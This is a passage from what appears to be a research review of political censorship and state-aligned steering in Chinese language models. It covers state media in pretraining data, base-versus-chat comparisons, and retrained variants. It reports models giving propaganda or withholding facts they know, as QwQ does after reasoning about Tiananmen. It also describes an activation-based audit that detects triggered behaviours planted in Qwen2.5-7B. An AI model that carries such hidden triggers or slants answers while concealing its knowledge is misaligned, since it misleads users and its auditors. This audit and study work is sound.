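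General web text made the model more favourable to the Chinese government even after the researchers had removed the pages that matched official articles. The experiment cannot separate several possible causes. Some official language may have escaped the matching, censors had deleted critical pages before anyone collected the data, and Chinese writers may view their country more warmly than English-language writers do. The further increase from scripted news is easier to attribute to the state, but the researchers matched articles by topics as broad as "business and finance", so the two sets of articles may still have covered different events.

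### Effects in other languages and models

The effect of scripted news was strongest when the researchers asked in Simplified Chinese, followed by Traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. This order matches how many tokens each language shares with Simplified Chinese. English answers also became more favourable, but less so. This pattern supports the assumption behind the language comparisons that a model draws most on text in the language of the question. But because official text in Chinese can also influence a model's English answers, a favourable answer in English need not come from censorship training.

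Answers about the other five countries in the test, including the United States and Russia, changed much less, so the added text had not simply made the model more positive about every government.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer, smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and reached the same main conclusions. Training fewer additional weights also made little difference. These checks matter because the published margins of error reflect only the choice of questions, not the variation from training the same model again with a different random seed.

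### From the experiment to real models

The text added to one copy of Llama 2 was all scripted news, but only 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX match state-coordinated media. A more realistic test would train one copy on ordinary Chinese web pages and another on the same pages with those matches removed. The experiment's three models don't allow this comparison, so the experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers but gives little idea of how much it changes a commercial model's answers.

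The order of training may also exaggerate the effect. Llama 2 was trained on the Chinese news after all its other data, and text used late in training tends to have more influence than text used early. In an ordinary corpus, official articles are mixed in with other text.

Post-training can weaken the effect too. When the researchers translated the 6,706 instructions into Chinese, the gap between the further-trained models and the original narrowed, although the instructions were not designed to change the model's politics. Chinese companies presumably do far more post-training in Chinese than this. That training could reduce a slant from the corpus, or strengthen it if the example answers follow the official line. So a finished chat model that answers frankly may still have been trained on a slanted corpus.

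As in the language comparisons, the win rate does not measure how much more favourable the answers were. The difference between this win rate of almost 80% and DeepSeek-R1's 99% win rate over GPT-4o also does not measure the effect of censorship training, because the two tests used different baselines. The experiment did not measure how often each checkpoint refused to answer.

### Text that censors removed

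The experiment added propaganda, but the Chinese state also removes text. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), by two of the experiment's researchers, compared Baidu Baike, a censored online encyclopedia, with Chinese-language Wikipedia. Baidu Baike reviews edits before publishing them, and on sensitive pages it accepts only government media as sources. It had no page on the June Fourth Incident or on the activist Chen Guangcheng. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page on Wu'erkaixi, a leader of the 1989 protests, the site returned an error.

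Developers had good reason to train on Baidu Baike anyway, because it had about 16 times as many entries as Chinese Wikipedia. Censorship contributed to this difference. Yang and Roberts cite research showing that when China blocked Wikipedia in 2005, even contributors outside the country wrote less because they had lost much of their audience. Blocking a site can therefore reduce the uncensored text available even to developers abroad.

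Yang and Roberts used word embeddings, an older technology in which each word has a list of numbers, calculated so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Another team had already produced embeddings from both encyclopedias with the same algorithm. For words related to democracy, the Communist Party and other political subjects, the researchers calculated:

favourability = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words

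They did this with two sets of positive and negative words. The first came from themes in party propaganda, with positive words for stability and prosperity and negative words for chaos and decline. The second was a general dictionary of such words. The table shows how many standard deviations Baidu Baike's score was above or below Wikipedia's.

| Subject | Propaganda themes | General dictionary |
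|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Compared with Wikipedia's text, Baidu Baike's consistently associated democracy with more negative words and the party with more positive ones. The difference for freedom and collective action was clear only with the propaganda themes. Embeddings from the *People's Daily* differed from Wikipedia's in broadly similar ways.

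The results for people the party denounces, such as dissidents, contradict each other. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike contained too little about these people for the embeddings to form strong associations. Two-thirds of the 18 people they tested had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, although Wikipedia is much smaller. If this explanation is right, removing text about someone leaves a model with little information about them rather than clearly negative associations.

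The researchers also used the embeddings in programs that labelled news headlines as positive or negative. Every program was trained on the same labelled headlines, and the source of the embeddings made little difference to overall accuracy. But the programs with Baidu Baike embeddings more often labelled headlines about freedom and collective action negative. Human readers had labelled one headline, in which Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy, positive, but one of these programs labelled it negative. The differences were smaller in the most accurate type of program, so a better program may partly compensate for slanted embeddings.

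This was early evidence that a political slant can pass from a corpus into a system with no censorship training. The comparison does not isolate the effect of removing text, because Baidu Baike's rules on sources also add official text. The two sites also have different contributors, and Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of censorship from those of such differences.

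Adding and removing text can have the same effect on the official share of a corpus but different effects on what a model can learn from it. Suppose 20 of 100 pages about a protest give the official account and 80 give independent ones. The state could raise the official share to half by publishing 60 more official pages, which would leave all 80 independent pages in the corpus, or by deleting 60 independent pages, which would leave only 20.

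| | Official pages | Independent pages | Official share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original web | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| After adding 60 official pages | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| After deleting 60 independent pages | 20 | 20 | 50% |

A model might give the official account more often whether state media pages are added to its training data or independent pages are deleted from it. After the additions, it can still learn from 80 independent pages, so it tends to know the facts even when it doesn't state them, and a researcher may be able to recover them by asking differently. After the deletions, it has only 20 independent pages, and there may be none about an obscure protest, so it tends not to learn the facts at all.

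Continued pretraining can't imitate the removal of censored pages from a training corpus, though it can imitate the addition of state media, because it does not take away what a model has already learned. Llama 2 still had whatever it had learned about the 1989 protests from its English corpus. To test the effect of removal, a researcher would have to pretrain two models from scratch, one on a corpus that includes the censored pages and one on the same corpus without them.

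### Behaviours the corpus could explain

The experiment explains steered answers better than it explains the other behaviours. Llama 2 came to deny that China is an autocracy and to call it a people's democracy without any censorship training. DeepSeek V4 Pro's similar claim about "whole-process people's democracy" could therefore also come from its training data, so official phrases alone are weak evidence of censorship training. Chinese developers' training data may contain an even larger share of official text than CulturaX does, because the rules on training data give developers a reason to prefer sources that the state has already approved.

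Gaps in the training data could explain some false answers, such as the claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist. Baidu Baike's thin coverage of dissidents makes this plausible, but neither study tested whether a language model trained on such a corpus produces fabricated biographies more often.

The corpus is a much less likely explanation for refusals, because newspaper articles contain few examples of an assistant declining to answer. A corpus of recent web pages may include refusals copied from other chatbots, but these would have to be about Chinese politics to produce the pattern found in audits. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Chinese models often refused to help with lawful political activity in China but helped with the same activity in a democracy. Nothing in Waight and colleagues' results suggests that training on state news would make a model do this.

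## Comparing a model before and after post-training

State news in a pretraining corpus can make a model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but it probably doesn't teach the model to refuse. A researcher can see what post-training adds by comparing a chat model with the base model it was built from. Both had the same pretraining, so the corpus alone cannot explain a difference between them.

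effect of post-training = chat model's rate − base model's rate

The difference between a model's answers before and after post-training reflects everything the developer did in post-training, and censorship training is only part of that. Subtracting the change on matched questions removes some of the other effects.

If the base model's answers already describe China as a "whole-process people's democracy", the chat model may have kept the phrase from pretraining.

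### How to question a base model

A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. Given "What happened in Beijing in June 1989?", it may write four more exam questions, because many web pages are lists of them. Counting that as a refusal would be a mistake.

One solution is to write the beginning of a text that the model can complete only by stating the fact, such as "On the night of 3 June 1989, soldiers in Beijing". A base model imitates the kind of document the opening appears to come from, so an opening in the style of Xinhua will tend to produce the official account, and one in the style of a human rights report one that contradicts it. A fair test uses several styles and samples many continuations of each.

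Researchers can also give the model several harmless example questions with answers, followed by the sensitive question, and let it write the next answer. A grader can compare these replies directly with a chat model's. But the examples push the model towards answering, since a refusal would break the pattern. For a similar reason, *Base LLMs refuse too*, a study of how base models respond to harmful requests, left out the usual introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant when it tested Meta's original LLaMA.

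A researcher can also skip the written answer and measure how likely the model considers two continuations of the same opening, one factual and one official:

preference = probability of the factual continuation ÷ probability of the official continuation

After the opening about soldiers in Beijing, the factual continuation might be "shot unarmed civilians" and the official one "restored public order". Suppose a base model assigns them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and its chat model assigns 0.001 and 0.01. The ratio of the first probability to the second falls from 2 to 0.1, so post-training has made the factual continuation 20 times less likely relative to the official one. The two continuations should have about the same number of tokens, because each extra token lowers a continuation's probability.

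*Are base models aligned by default?* used a simple version of this method to study a different subject, the ethical tendencies of Qwen3 base models. It gave the models 28 scenarios about AI agents, each ending in "I would choose to", and compared the probabilities of next words such as "refuse" and "decline" with those of words such as "help" and "write". The method needs no grader and can detect a shift too small to change a model's usual answer.

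Whichever method a researcher uses, both checkpoints should receive the same text. Developers train chat models with special markers around each message, and some learned refusals may depend on those markers. If only the chat model's prompts include them, the two checkpoints will differ in prompt format as well as training. Researchers can test the chat model with and without the markers to measure how much they affect its answers.

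### Few direct comparisons

Comparisons of base and post-trained models on Chinese politics are hard to find for Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM or Yi. The audits by Pan and Xu, CEIAS and others tested models that had already been post-trained. Frank concludes from experiments on open models that post-training teaches a model how to handle sensitive topics without removing its knowledge, but those experiments did not compare each model with its own base checkpoint.

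Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, shows why it would help to test the base model too. It refused none of Frank's questions about Chinese politics when they were asked in English and 6.2% when they were asked in Chinese. Frank infers that its post-training never taught it to restrict the subject. That may well be right, but post-training could also have made an evasive base model more open, and the base model's answers would distinguish the two explanations.

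The nearest published figures are for ordinary harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while chat models refused 90% and 3%. Post-training therefore added 42 percentage points, but a researcher who assumed that base models never refuse would have attributed all 90 to it. In the two models whose refusal mechanism the study examined most closely, a small Qwen 1.5 and Google's Gemma 2, chat training mainly strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had.

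These figures say nothing about Tiananmen, but they make it unsafe to assume that a Chinese base model would answer every political question frankly.

### Comparing activations instead of answers

Haselhorst and colleagues compared the activations of two models as they read a prompt. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces and the next layer uses. Post-training changes the activations for almost any prompt because it changes the model's tone, format and much else. The raw difference in activations between a base model and its chat model would therefore reveal little about politics.

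To remove the general differences, the researchers take a public model, called the anchor, and train it to reproduce the activations of the model under suspicion on harmless prompts. For a chat model, the natural anchor is a base model. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers used between 3,000 and 30,000 of them. Training adjusts the anchor's weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

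training error = average over harmless prompts x of Σₗ ‖Rₗ(x) − Sₗ(x)‖²

Sₗ(x) is the list of activations in layer l of the suspect model, and Rₗ(x) is the same list for the anchor being trained. The double bars give the size of the difference between the two lists, and Σₗ sums over the layers. In practice, the researchers also scale each layer's error so that the later layers, which have larger activations, do not dominate the sum.

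The trained anchor, now called the reference, handles recipes and coding questions much as the suspect does. If the harmless prompts never mentioned Tiananmen, however, the reference has had no chance to learn what the suspect does with that subject. The researchers then give both models new prompts and measure the difference that remains:

score(x) = Σₗ ‖Rₗ(x) − Sₗ(x)‖

They also calculate a version that ignores the size of the activations and uses only the angle between the two lists:

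angle score(x) = Σₗ [1 − cosine of the angle between Rₗ(x) and Sₗ(x)]

Like subtracting the control questions in an audit, this removes the changes post-training made everywhere and leaves those it made in particular places. The researchers take the activations at the last token of the prompt, so the models do not have to write anything.

The new prompts formed 518 groups of ten. Claude wrote them to cover ordinary uses of a chatbot, along with a few groups close to the behaviours under test, including one on politically sensitive topics in China. The researchers expressed each group's result as a z-score:

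z = (group's average score − average for harmless prompts) ÷ standard deviation for harmless prompts

A z-score above about 1.6 puts a group in roughly the top 5%.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on models with behaviours that they or others had planted. In one case, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. In another, the model favoured redistribution, but only when a user claimed to work for the US federal government and asked about policy. The table compares these models with the two Chinese models.

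| Model | Behaviour | z-score, by size | z-score, by angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | Voldemort quotes (planted) | 40.44 | 204.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | Political slant for federal staff (planted) | 4.81 | 6.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sensitive Chinese topics | 4.33 | 5.01 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Sensitive Chinese topics | 1.76 | 0.85 |

Qwen's signal is clear, though weaker than that of any planted behaviour with a result in the table. DeepSeek's signal is weak, and when measured by angle it does not reach the top 5% threshold.

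### Which models, and which z-scores

The paper describes the Chinese models inconsistently. The detailed results identify the Qwen suspect as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model, and compare it with a base anchor. Another appendix lists both Chinese suspects as base models, but it also describes the Qwen test as training a base anchor to reproduce the chat model's activations. The Qwen suspect was therefore almost certainly the chat model. This matters because an unusual response in a base model would point to pretraining, the opposite of what the researchers conclude.

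The appendix lists the DeepSeek model as deepseek-llm-7b-base, a base checkpoint. If that is correct, the test did not examine DeepSeek's post-training, so the weak signal is not evidence about it. If the listing is a mistake, the model is still an early one with 7 billion parameters, not one of the V3, V4 or R1 models that audits found to be heavily restricted.

The anchor is uncertain too. Haselhorst and colleagues write in their limitations section that the anchors for the censorship tests shared a "base family" with the suspects but were not their direct ancestors. The anchor and the suspect may therefore have learned from somewhat different corpora, which would weaken the comparison's main advantage. The choice of anchor can also make a large difference to the results. In two tests of planted behaviours, replacing a Qwen anchor with a Llama one lowered the z-scores from 7–10 to 3–4.

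The appendix also gives different z-scores for Qwen, 4.40 by size and 3.60 by angle. The paper does not explain the difference, but it uses two baselines, which can produce different z-scores from the same activations. The main definition compares a group with a separate set of harmless prompts, while the appendix compares it with the average and spread of all 518 groups.

The order of the groups also seems to differ between the appendix and the main table, which a different baseline cannot explain. According to the appendix, the China group ranked first of the 518. The main table gives a ranking score for the top ten, which is 1 if the most relevant groups come first. Claude had rated two groups as relevant to Chinese censorship, so a ranking with the more relevant one first would score at least 0.61. Qwen scored 0.49 by size and 0.26 by angle, which correspond to second and seventh place,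 so the table and the appendix may come from different training runs. Qwen's result is still unlikely to be luck, because a randomly chosen group would finish in the top seven only about once in 74 attempts.

DeepSeek's China group ranked in the top 5% but outside the top ten. A randomly chosen group would rank in the top 5% one time in 20.

### What the Llama-2 control rules out

Haselhorst and colleagues ran the same procedure on the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 to check whether the Qwen result was a side effect of the method. Political prompts might always differ between a base model and a chat model, or WildChat might contain so little about China that any reference would do badly on the subject. In the Llama 2 test, the China group scored below the average for harmless prompts, so both explanations are unlikely.

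General safety tuning does not easily explain the result either. The 518 groups included requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft, which companies everywhere train their models to refuse. In the appendix's ranking, Qwen differed from the reference more on Chinese politics than on any of these requests. However, people do send such requests to ChatGPT, so the reference may have learned from the WildChat prompts how Qwen handles them.

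The control leaves other explanations open. Alibaba presumably trains its chat models on more questions about China than Meta does. If that training included many ordinary answers about Chinese politics, it could change the activations without restricting what the model says. The score measures how much the two models differ but not in which direction, so a model that had become franker about Tiananmen could produce the same score as one that had become more evasive. Equally sensitive questions about another country would be a useful further control, and comparing the two models' written answers to the prompts in the China group would also help.

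The signal may also understate the effect of post-training. All 518 groups were in English, while Chinese models are often more restricted in Chinese. WildChat is multilingual, and the researchers did not filter it by language, so it may contain questions about Chinese politics. Training on those questions could have given the reference some of the behaviour it was supposed to lack.

Haselhorst and colleagues rightly warn that comparing a model before and after post-training cannot establish intent. They contradict this in their detailed discussion of Qwen, where they express "high confidence" that the behaviour is "deliberately post-trained in", and they repeat the point in a caption. The Llama-2 control supports the narrower claim that something specific to Qwen's post-training changed how the model processes these topics.

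### GLM-4 and GLM-Z1

Frank's tests include two Zhipu models that look like another before-and-after pair. GLM-Z1-9B is a reasoning model, trained to write out its thinking before it answers, and GLM-4-9B is an ordinary model of the same size. Frank describes them as having the same architecture but different post-training.

Frank asked both models 16 hostile questions in Chinese about politically sensitive topics. Gemini scored their answers for steering, from 1 for neutral to 5 for propaganda, leaving out refusals. GLM-4 averaged 1.08 and GLM-Z1 averaged 3.75. GLM-4 refused three of the questions, and GLM-Z1 refused three or four, depending on which of Frank's tables is used.

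Gemini tends to flag more official framing than human readers do, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Gemini flagged almost none in GLM-4's answers. Human reviewers agreed about GLM-4, rating 88% of its Chinese replies accurate and none of them propaganda. They did not review GLM-Z1. In English, GLM-Z1 gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's questions, so whatever changed its answers mainly affected the Chinese ones.

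Attributing the gap to post-training requires knowing that the two models share their pretraining, which Zhipu's documents do not establish. *GLM 4*, the project's GitHub page, lists the GLM-4-9B series as a June 2024 release, separate from the later 0414 series, which includes GLM-Z1-9B. According to *GLM-4-9B-Chat-0414*, an early description of an ordinary chat model in the later series, Zhipu added more code and reasoning data during pretraining. If Frank used the 2024 model, the two models' pretraining corpora probably differ.

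Zhipu writes that it built GLM-Z1-32B from GLM-4-32B and used the same techniques for the smaller, 9-billion-parameter reasoning model, *GLM-4-Z1-9B-0414*. Its description does not name the checkpoint from which the smaller model started.

Frank also calls GLM-4 a "base" model at one point. This probably means only that it lacks the extra reasoning training, because GLM-4 answers and refuses questions like a chat model. If so, even with a shared corpus, the comparison would show the effect of reasoning training on a model that had already been through ordinary post-training, not the effect of all post-training.

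That would still be interesting, because reasoning training is mostly about mathematics, code and logic. Zhipu mentions two other steps in training the larger reasoning model that could affect political answers. One is a "cold start", which usually means fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning. If another Chinese model wrote those examples, they could have passed on its steering. The other is general reinforcement learning from comparisons between pairs of answers, which could reward official framing if the people or models making the comparisons preferred it.

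Zhipu's 32-billion-parameter models would allow a better test because the company documents how it developed each one. It pretrained GLM-4-32B-Base, post-trained that model to produce GLM-4-32B, and then developed GLM-Z1-32B from GLM-4-32B. Asking all three the same questions in Chinese and English would show at which step the steering appeared.

### What base models have already learned

The before-and-after design works best if the base model learned only from text that people wrote for other people. Recent base models have often also learned from chatbot answers, including refusals, which have filled the web since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that chat training mainly reinforced an existing refusal mechanism in newer models, but did not find this pattern in LLaMA 1, whose training data predates ChatGPT. This fits the idea that newer base models learned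 to refuse from chatbot text, although LLaMA 1 differs from them in other ways too.

Developers also add such material themselves. Alibaba has said that it used earlier Qwen models to filter Qwen2's pretraining data and to write some of it. It also said that the data included instructions of the kind normally used in post-training. Zhipu's GLM-4-32B-Base was trained on a large amount of synthetic reasoning data. Qwen's page for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B includes sample code that sends the model chat messages. The code shows that the base model can receive text in that format, but not how much of its training used that format.

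If an earlier Qwen chat model had been through censorship training and then wrote part of the next model's corpus, the new base model could learn steered answers before its own post-training began, through a form of distillation. Comparing the new model before and after post-training would then understate the effect of censorship training. Suppose the new chat model steers 60% of its answers on sensitive topics and its base model steers 35%. A researcher who simply compared the two would attribute 25 points to post-training and 35 to the corpus. But if 20 of those 35 points came from text written by the earlier chat model, censorship training accounts for 45 points in all, 25 directly and 20 through the corpus.

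Comparing the base model with the chat model measures only the changes the company made after pretraining, so it misses any censorship that came from filtering the pretraining corpus to satisfy the regulator.

A base model that steers or refuses is therefore weaker evidence for the influence of the ordinary Chinese web than it appears. A frank base model is easier to interpret. If it readily gives the facts about Tiananmen and the chat model trained from it does not, the corpus evidently did not prevent the model from learning or stating them, so something in post-training must have changed its behaviour.

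To reduce the problem, researchers could test checkpoints from earlier in pretraining, before the developer added instructions and synthetic answers. They could also measure how likely a base model is to begin its reply with a standard apology, using matched questions about China and other countries. If the apology is much more likely after a question about Tiananmen than after one about the Kent State shootings, the corpus probably contains answers from a censored chatbot.

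### Everything else that post-training changes

Even with a clean base model, the comparison cannot isolate the effects of censorship training. Training a model to be polite, give balanced answers or avoid insults could also soften what it says about a government. Comparing a Western base model with its chat version can show whether ordinary post-training changes answers about China differently from answers about other countries.

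Other changes are specific to Chinese companies but are not censorship training. Developers usually teach a model its name and who made it. Ozerov found that some models became more favourable to China when told they were working inside a company in China. A model that has learned that it is Qwen, made by Alibaba, might shift in a similar way without having been trained on any censored answers. Post-training also tends to include more Chinese text when the customers are Chinese.

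Checkpoints saved during post-training would help separate these causes. If steering appeared after fine-tuning on example answers, researchers would look for it in those examples, and if it appeared only after reinforcement learning, they would examine the reward. Most developers publish only the base model and the finished chat model, so outsiders usually see the combined effect of all the post-training steps.

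## Differences among Chinese models, and Chinese models retrained abroad

Developers rarely publish the checkpoints that would show where in training a restriction appeared, but researchers can still compare finished models from different Chinese developers, and compare Chinese models with versions retrained abroad. Chinese developers share a language, a censored web and a regulator, so if their models answer very differently, those shared conditions cannot fully explain the answers. When a company abroad retrains a Chinese model, it changes the post-training but not the pretraining corpus.

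### Alibaba's answers and Zhipu's

Frank had people read the answers that four small models gave in Chinese to hostile questions about topics such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. Three came from Chinese companies, and the fourth, Phi-4-mini, came from Microsoft. An answer could belong to more than one category, so the rows can add up to more than 100%.

| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused | Wrong facts |
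|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| "DeepSeek-R1-7B" | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

A second reader agreed fully on which answers were refusals and largely on which were propaganda (0.79, where 1 is full agreement), but much less on evasion (0.40). Frank counts 32 answers per model, but the Chinese set has only 16 questions, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The totals are consistent with each model answering every question twice, once normally and once with an unrelated change to its internal activity. Even so, the gap between Qwen and GLM-4 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

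The second row is weak evidence about DeepSeek. "DeepSeek-R1-7B" is a distilled model, which DeepSeek made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from R1. It was therefore pretrained on Alibaba's corpus, and its propaganda could come from that corpus, from R1's answers or from both. In effect, the table compares two Chinese developers, Alibaba and Zhipu.

As with the CEIAS results, neither the shared Chinese web nor the shared regulator can explain this gap by itself. Zhipu may have used more English text or filtered its Chinese text differently, but comparing finished models cannot separate the effects of those choices from those of different post-training.

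GLM-4 is also an exception among the Chinese models that Frank tested. Gemini graded the answers on the five-point steering scale, and GLM-4 scored close to 1, while the other seven scored between 3.54 and 5. One of the seven, MiniCPM4.1 from the Chinese group OpenBMB, scored 4.38 and refused nothing.

Yi-1.5-9B may be another exception, since it almost never refused Frank's questions, but a low refusal rate doesn't rule out steering. MiniCPM4.1 and two Qwen models refused even less often and steered heavily. Frank left Yi out of the main results because of problems with the data, and published no steering score for it.

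### How much the developers have in common

Larger and newer models also differ in some ways and agree in others. In Ozerov's chart of 25 models, the six with the strongest pro-China lean are all Chinese: two from DeepSeek and one each from Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Zhipu. But MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, leans less towards China than Google's Gemini 4 Argon or Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Ozerov also found that DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely did and tended to endorse official positions instead.

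In another test, models from three Chinese developers had similar results. Nous Research, an American company that retrains open models, describes the test in *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026). It used 803 prompts about freedom of expression, surveillance, the environment and four other subjects. For each prompt, Nous listed two to four facts that a good answer should contain. A language model, Grok 4.7, checked each answer for those facts and for propaganda, defined as adopting the Chinese state's account as the answer's own. Grok had to quote any phrase it counted as propaganda.

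| Model | Answers with propaganda | Fact score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22% | 2.32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16% | 2.39 |
| GLM 5.3 | 15% | 3.10 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 0.5% | 2.58 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0.3% | 3.65 |

All three Chinese models produced propaganda at least 30 times as often as Google's Gemma. The fact scores differed less clearly by country, since GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, gave more of the facts than Gemma did. A low fact score is therefore poor evidence of censorship. Unanswered prompts were counted as free of propaganda, which favours models that refuse to answer.

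These results make a common cause more plausible for steered answers than for refusals. They do not identify the cause, because both official text on the web and the regulator's tests would affect all three companies. The gap could also narrow as developers copy one another or train on one another's answers.

GLM 5.3's result also makes it harder to call Zhipu an open developer. GLM-4-9B, an older and much smaller model, produced no propaganda in Frank's test, though that test used different questions and languages. GLM-5 did badly in Mandarin in the CEIAS test, and GLM-Z1 steered far more than GLM-4. One company's models can evidently differ as much from one another as from a competitor's.

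### What a count of refusals leaves out

The contrast between developers can also depend on which refusals researchers count as political censorship. *R1dacted* collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censors, about 90% of them written by people on Reddit and Twitter, after excluding every prompt that any of three American models flagged as unsafe. The filter mattered because OpenAI's o3-mini-high had censored about 83% of an existing set of prompts about sensitive Chinese topics. Many of those prompts were harmful in the ordinary sense, so a Chinese model's refusals of them would have been weak evidence of political censorship.

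When the researchers put the 10,030 prompts to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, they found only 13 clear refusals, mostly about Tiananmen. They concluded that QwQ has no strong pattern of censorship.

The figure of 13 refusals out of 10,030 may make QwQ look far more open than it is. Only 2.7% of R1's own censored replies were refusals, or about 270, which is still far more than QwQ's 13. The other 97.3% were stock answers praising China or its policies, such as a statement that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times". A count of clear refusals would therefore have missed almost all of R1's censorship, and the researchers do not say how many of QwQ's answers followed the official line.

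Frank's readers found that 94% of the Chinese answers from Qwen2.5-7B, another Alibaba model from about the same period, were propaganda and none were refusals. If QwQ behaves at all similarly, counting refusals would be a poor way to measure how much it steers its answers, though it may steer them less in English.

The choice of prompts also favours QwQ. The researchers selected only prompts that R1 censors, and a set selected from QwQ's failures would make R1 look better. This probably explains only part of the difference, since R1 also censored most of 2,880 new questions, including every question in 66 of 96 categories.

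When asked to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square, QwQ wrote out reasoning that gave the dates of the protests and the crackdown and noted that many people were killed. It then declined to give a summary because the topic was too sensitive. It had evidently learned the main facts from its training corpus, so a gap in its knowledge does not explain the refusal. QwQ's official website was much stricter than the downloaded model, which suggests that Alibaba relied partly on external filters.

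DeepSeek's own models provide a closer comparison. V3 gave stock answers to 12.9% of the prompts that R1 censored and refused another 0.5%. DeepSeek built both models from the same base model, so the pretraining corpus cannot explain the difference. Some of the difference comes from selecting prompts that R1 censors. The researchers also used V3 through Microsoft's Azure service, which may add its own filters, but those would normally increase censorship, and V3 showed less. Something in R1's later training probably made it much more likely to give the official answer.

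### The Qwen series

Changes within one company's models can show whether a restriction follows the developer's decisions. Frank compared four Qwen models on the 16 Chinese questions.

| Model | Release | Refused | Average steering score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
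| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Frank concludes that Alibaba's models moved from refusing to steering. Counting only refusals would have made the Qwen3.5 models look uncensored, although Gemini gave their answers the highest possible steering score.

The evidence for a change over time is weaker. Refusals rose before they fell, and the fall was only four questions. Gemini also labelled two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers as close to refusals because they were short scripts with almost no content. Steering was already high in 2024, so it had little room to rise, and nobody has checked the perfect scores against human readers' judgments. The models also differ in size. Frank calls the trend suggestive, which seems right.

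Steering predates Qwen3.5. Leonard Lin's *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* (2024) tested a model from before Qwen2.5. Willison (2024) reports that Lin found over 80% fewer refusals in Chinese than in English on the same questions, and that some of the Chinese answers amounted to nationalist propaganda. Lin chose questions that the model refused in English and then translated them, which exaggerates the difference, but Alibaba's model was already answering many sensitive questions in Chinese that it refused in English.

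SpeechMap, a public research project, tested Qwen3 in May 2025 and found a different pattern, with the most thorough censorship in Chinese, some in English, and a less consistent effect in Finnish, according to the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). These shifts are hard to attribute to the Chinese web, which did not become more open and then more closed between mid-2024 and early 2026. Alibaba must have changed its selection of text, its post-training or both.

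The regulator's tests give companies a reason to replace refusals with approved answers, because a model may refuse at most 5% of the questions it is supposed to answer. But that limit was already in the 2024 document, so it doesn't explain why refusals increased in Qwen3.

Qwen3 also generated text about restrictions on its answers. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that researchers at the China Media Project got the model to explain how it answered a question about China's international reputation, and it wrote that it had to "follow specific guidelines" to keep the answer positive. A model's account of itself is unreliable, but newspaper articles rarely contain instructions for an assistant, so this text more plausibly comes from post-training than from the pretraining corpus.

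The newest generation may differ again. Qwen listed Qwen4 models among its downloads by early December 2026, after all of these tests.

### Perplexity's R1 1776

Retraining can change a Chinese model's behaviour without changing its pretraining. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, put the number of models derived from Qwen at more than 100,000. Most of the companies and hobbyists who made them presumably wanted a better model for a particular task, but a few set out to remove political restrictions.

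An early and prominent case was R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025. Perplexity made it by retraining R1 with prompts in several languages on about 300 censored topics. *R1dacted* found that R1 1776 gave no censored replies to the paper's 10,030 prompts.

However, R1 1776's answers were not especially accurate. The researchers compared its answers to 600 of the prompts with answers obtained from the original R1 despite its restriction. GPT-4.1 rated the original's answer more accurate 58% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did so 62.5% of the time. One of R1 1776's answers described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. According to GPT-4.1's assessment, Qin's activism dated from the 1970s, and he had signed the charter but not written it.

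The original R1's answers are better evidence about the corpus than R1 1776's, because R1 1776 could have learned some of its facts from Perplexity's retraining material. The original R1's answers show that its weights already contained facts that the model normally left out. R1 1776's error about Qin suggests that when a developer tries to remove censorship by training a model to discuss repression, the model can wrongly place a dissident at the best-known protest.

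### Retrained Qwen models in 2026

Three companies published measurements of retrained or edited Qwen models in October and November 2026.

| Company | Original model | What it counted | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI | Qwen3.8-27B | Censored answers to 113 questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Answers with censorship, bias or propaganda, on 500 questions | 46.6% | 4.0% |
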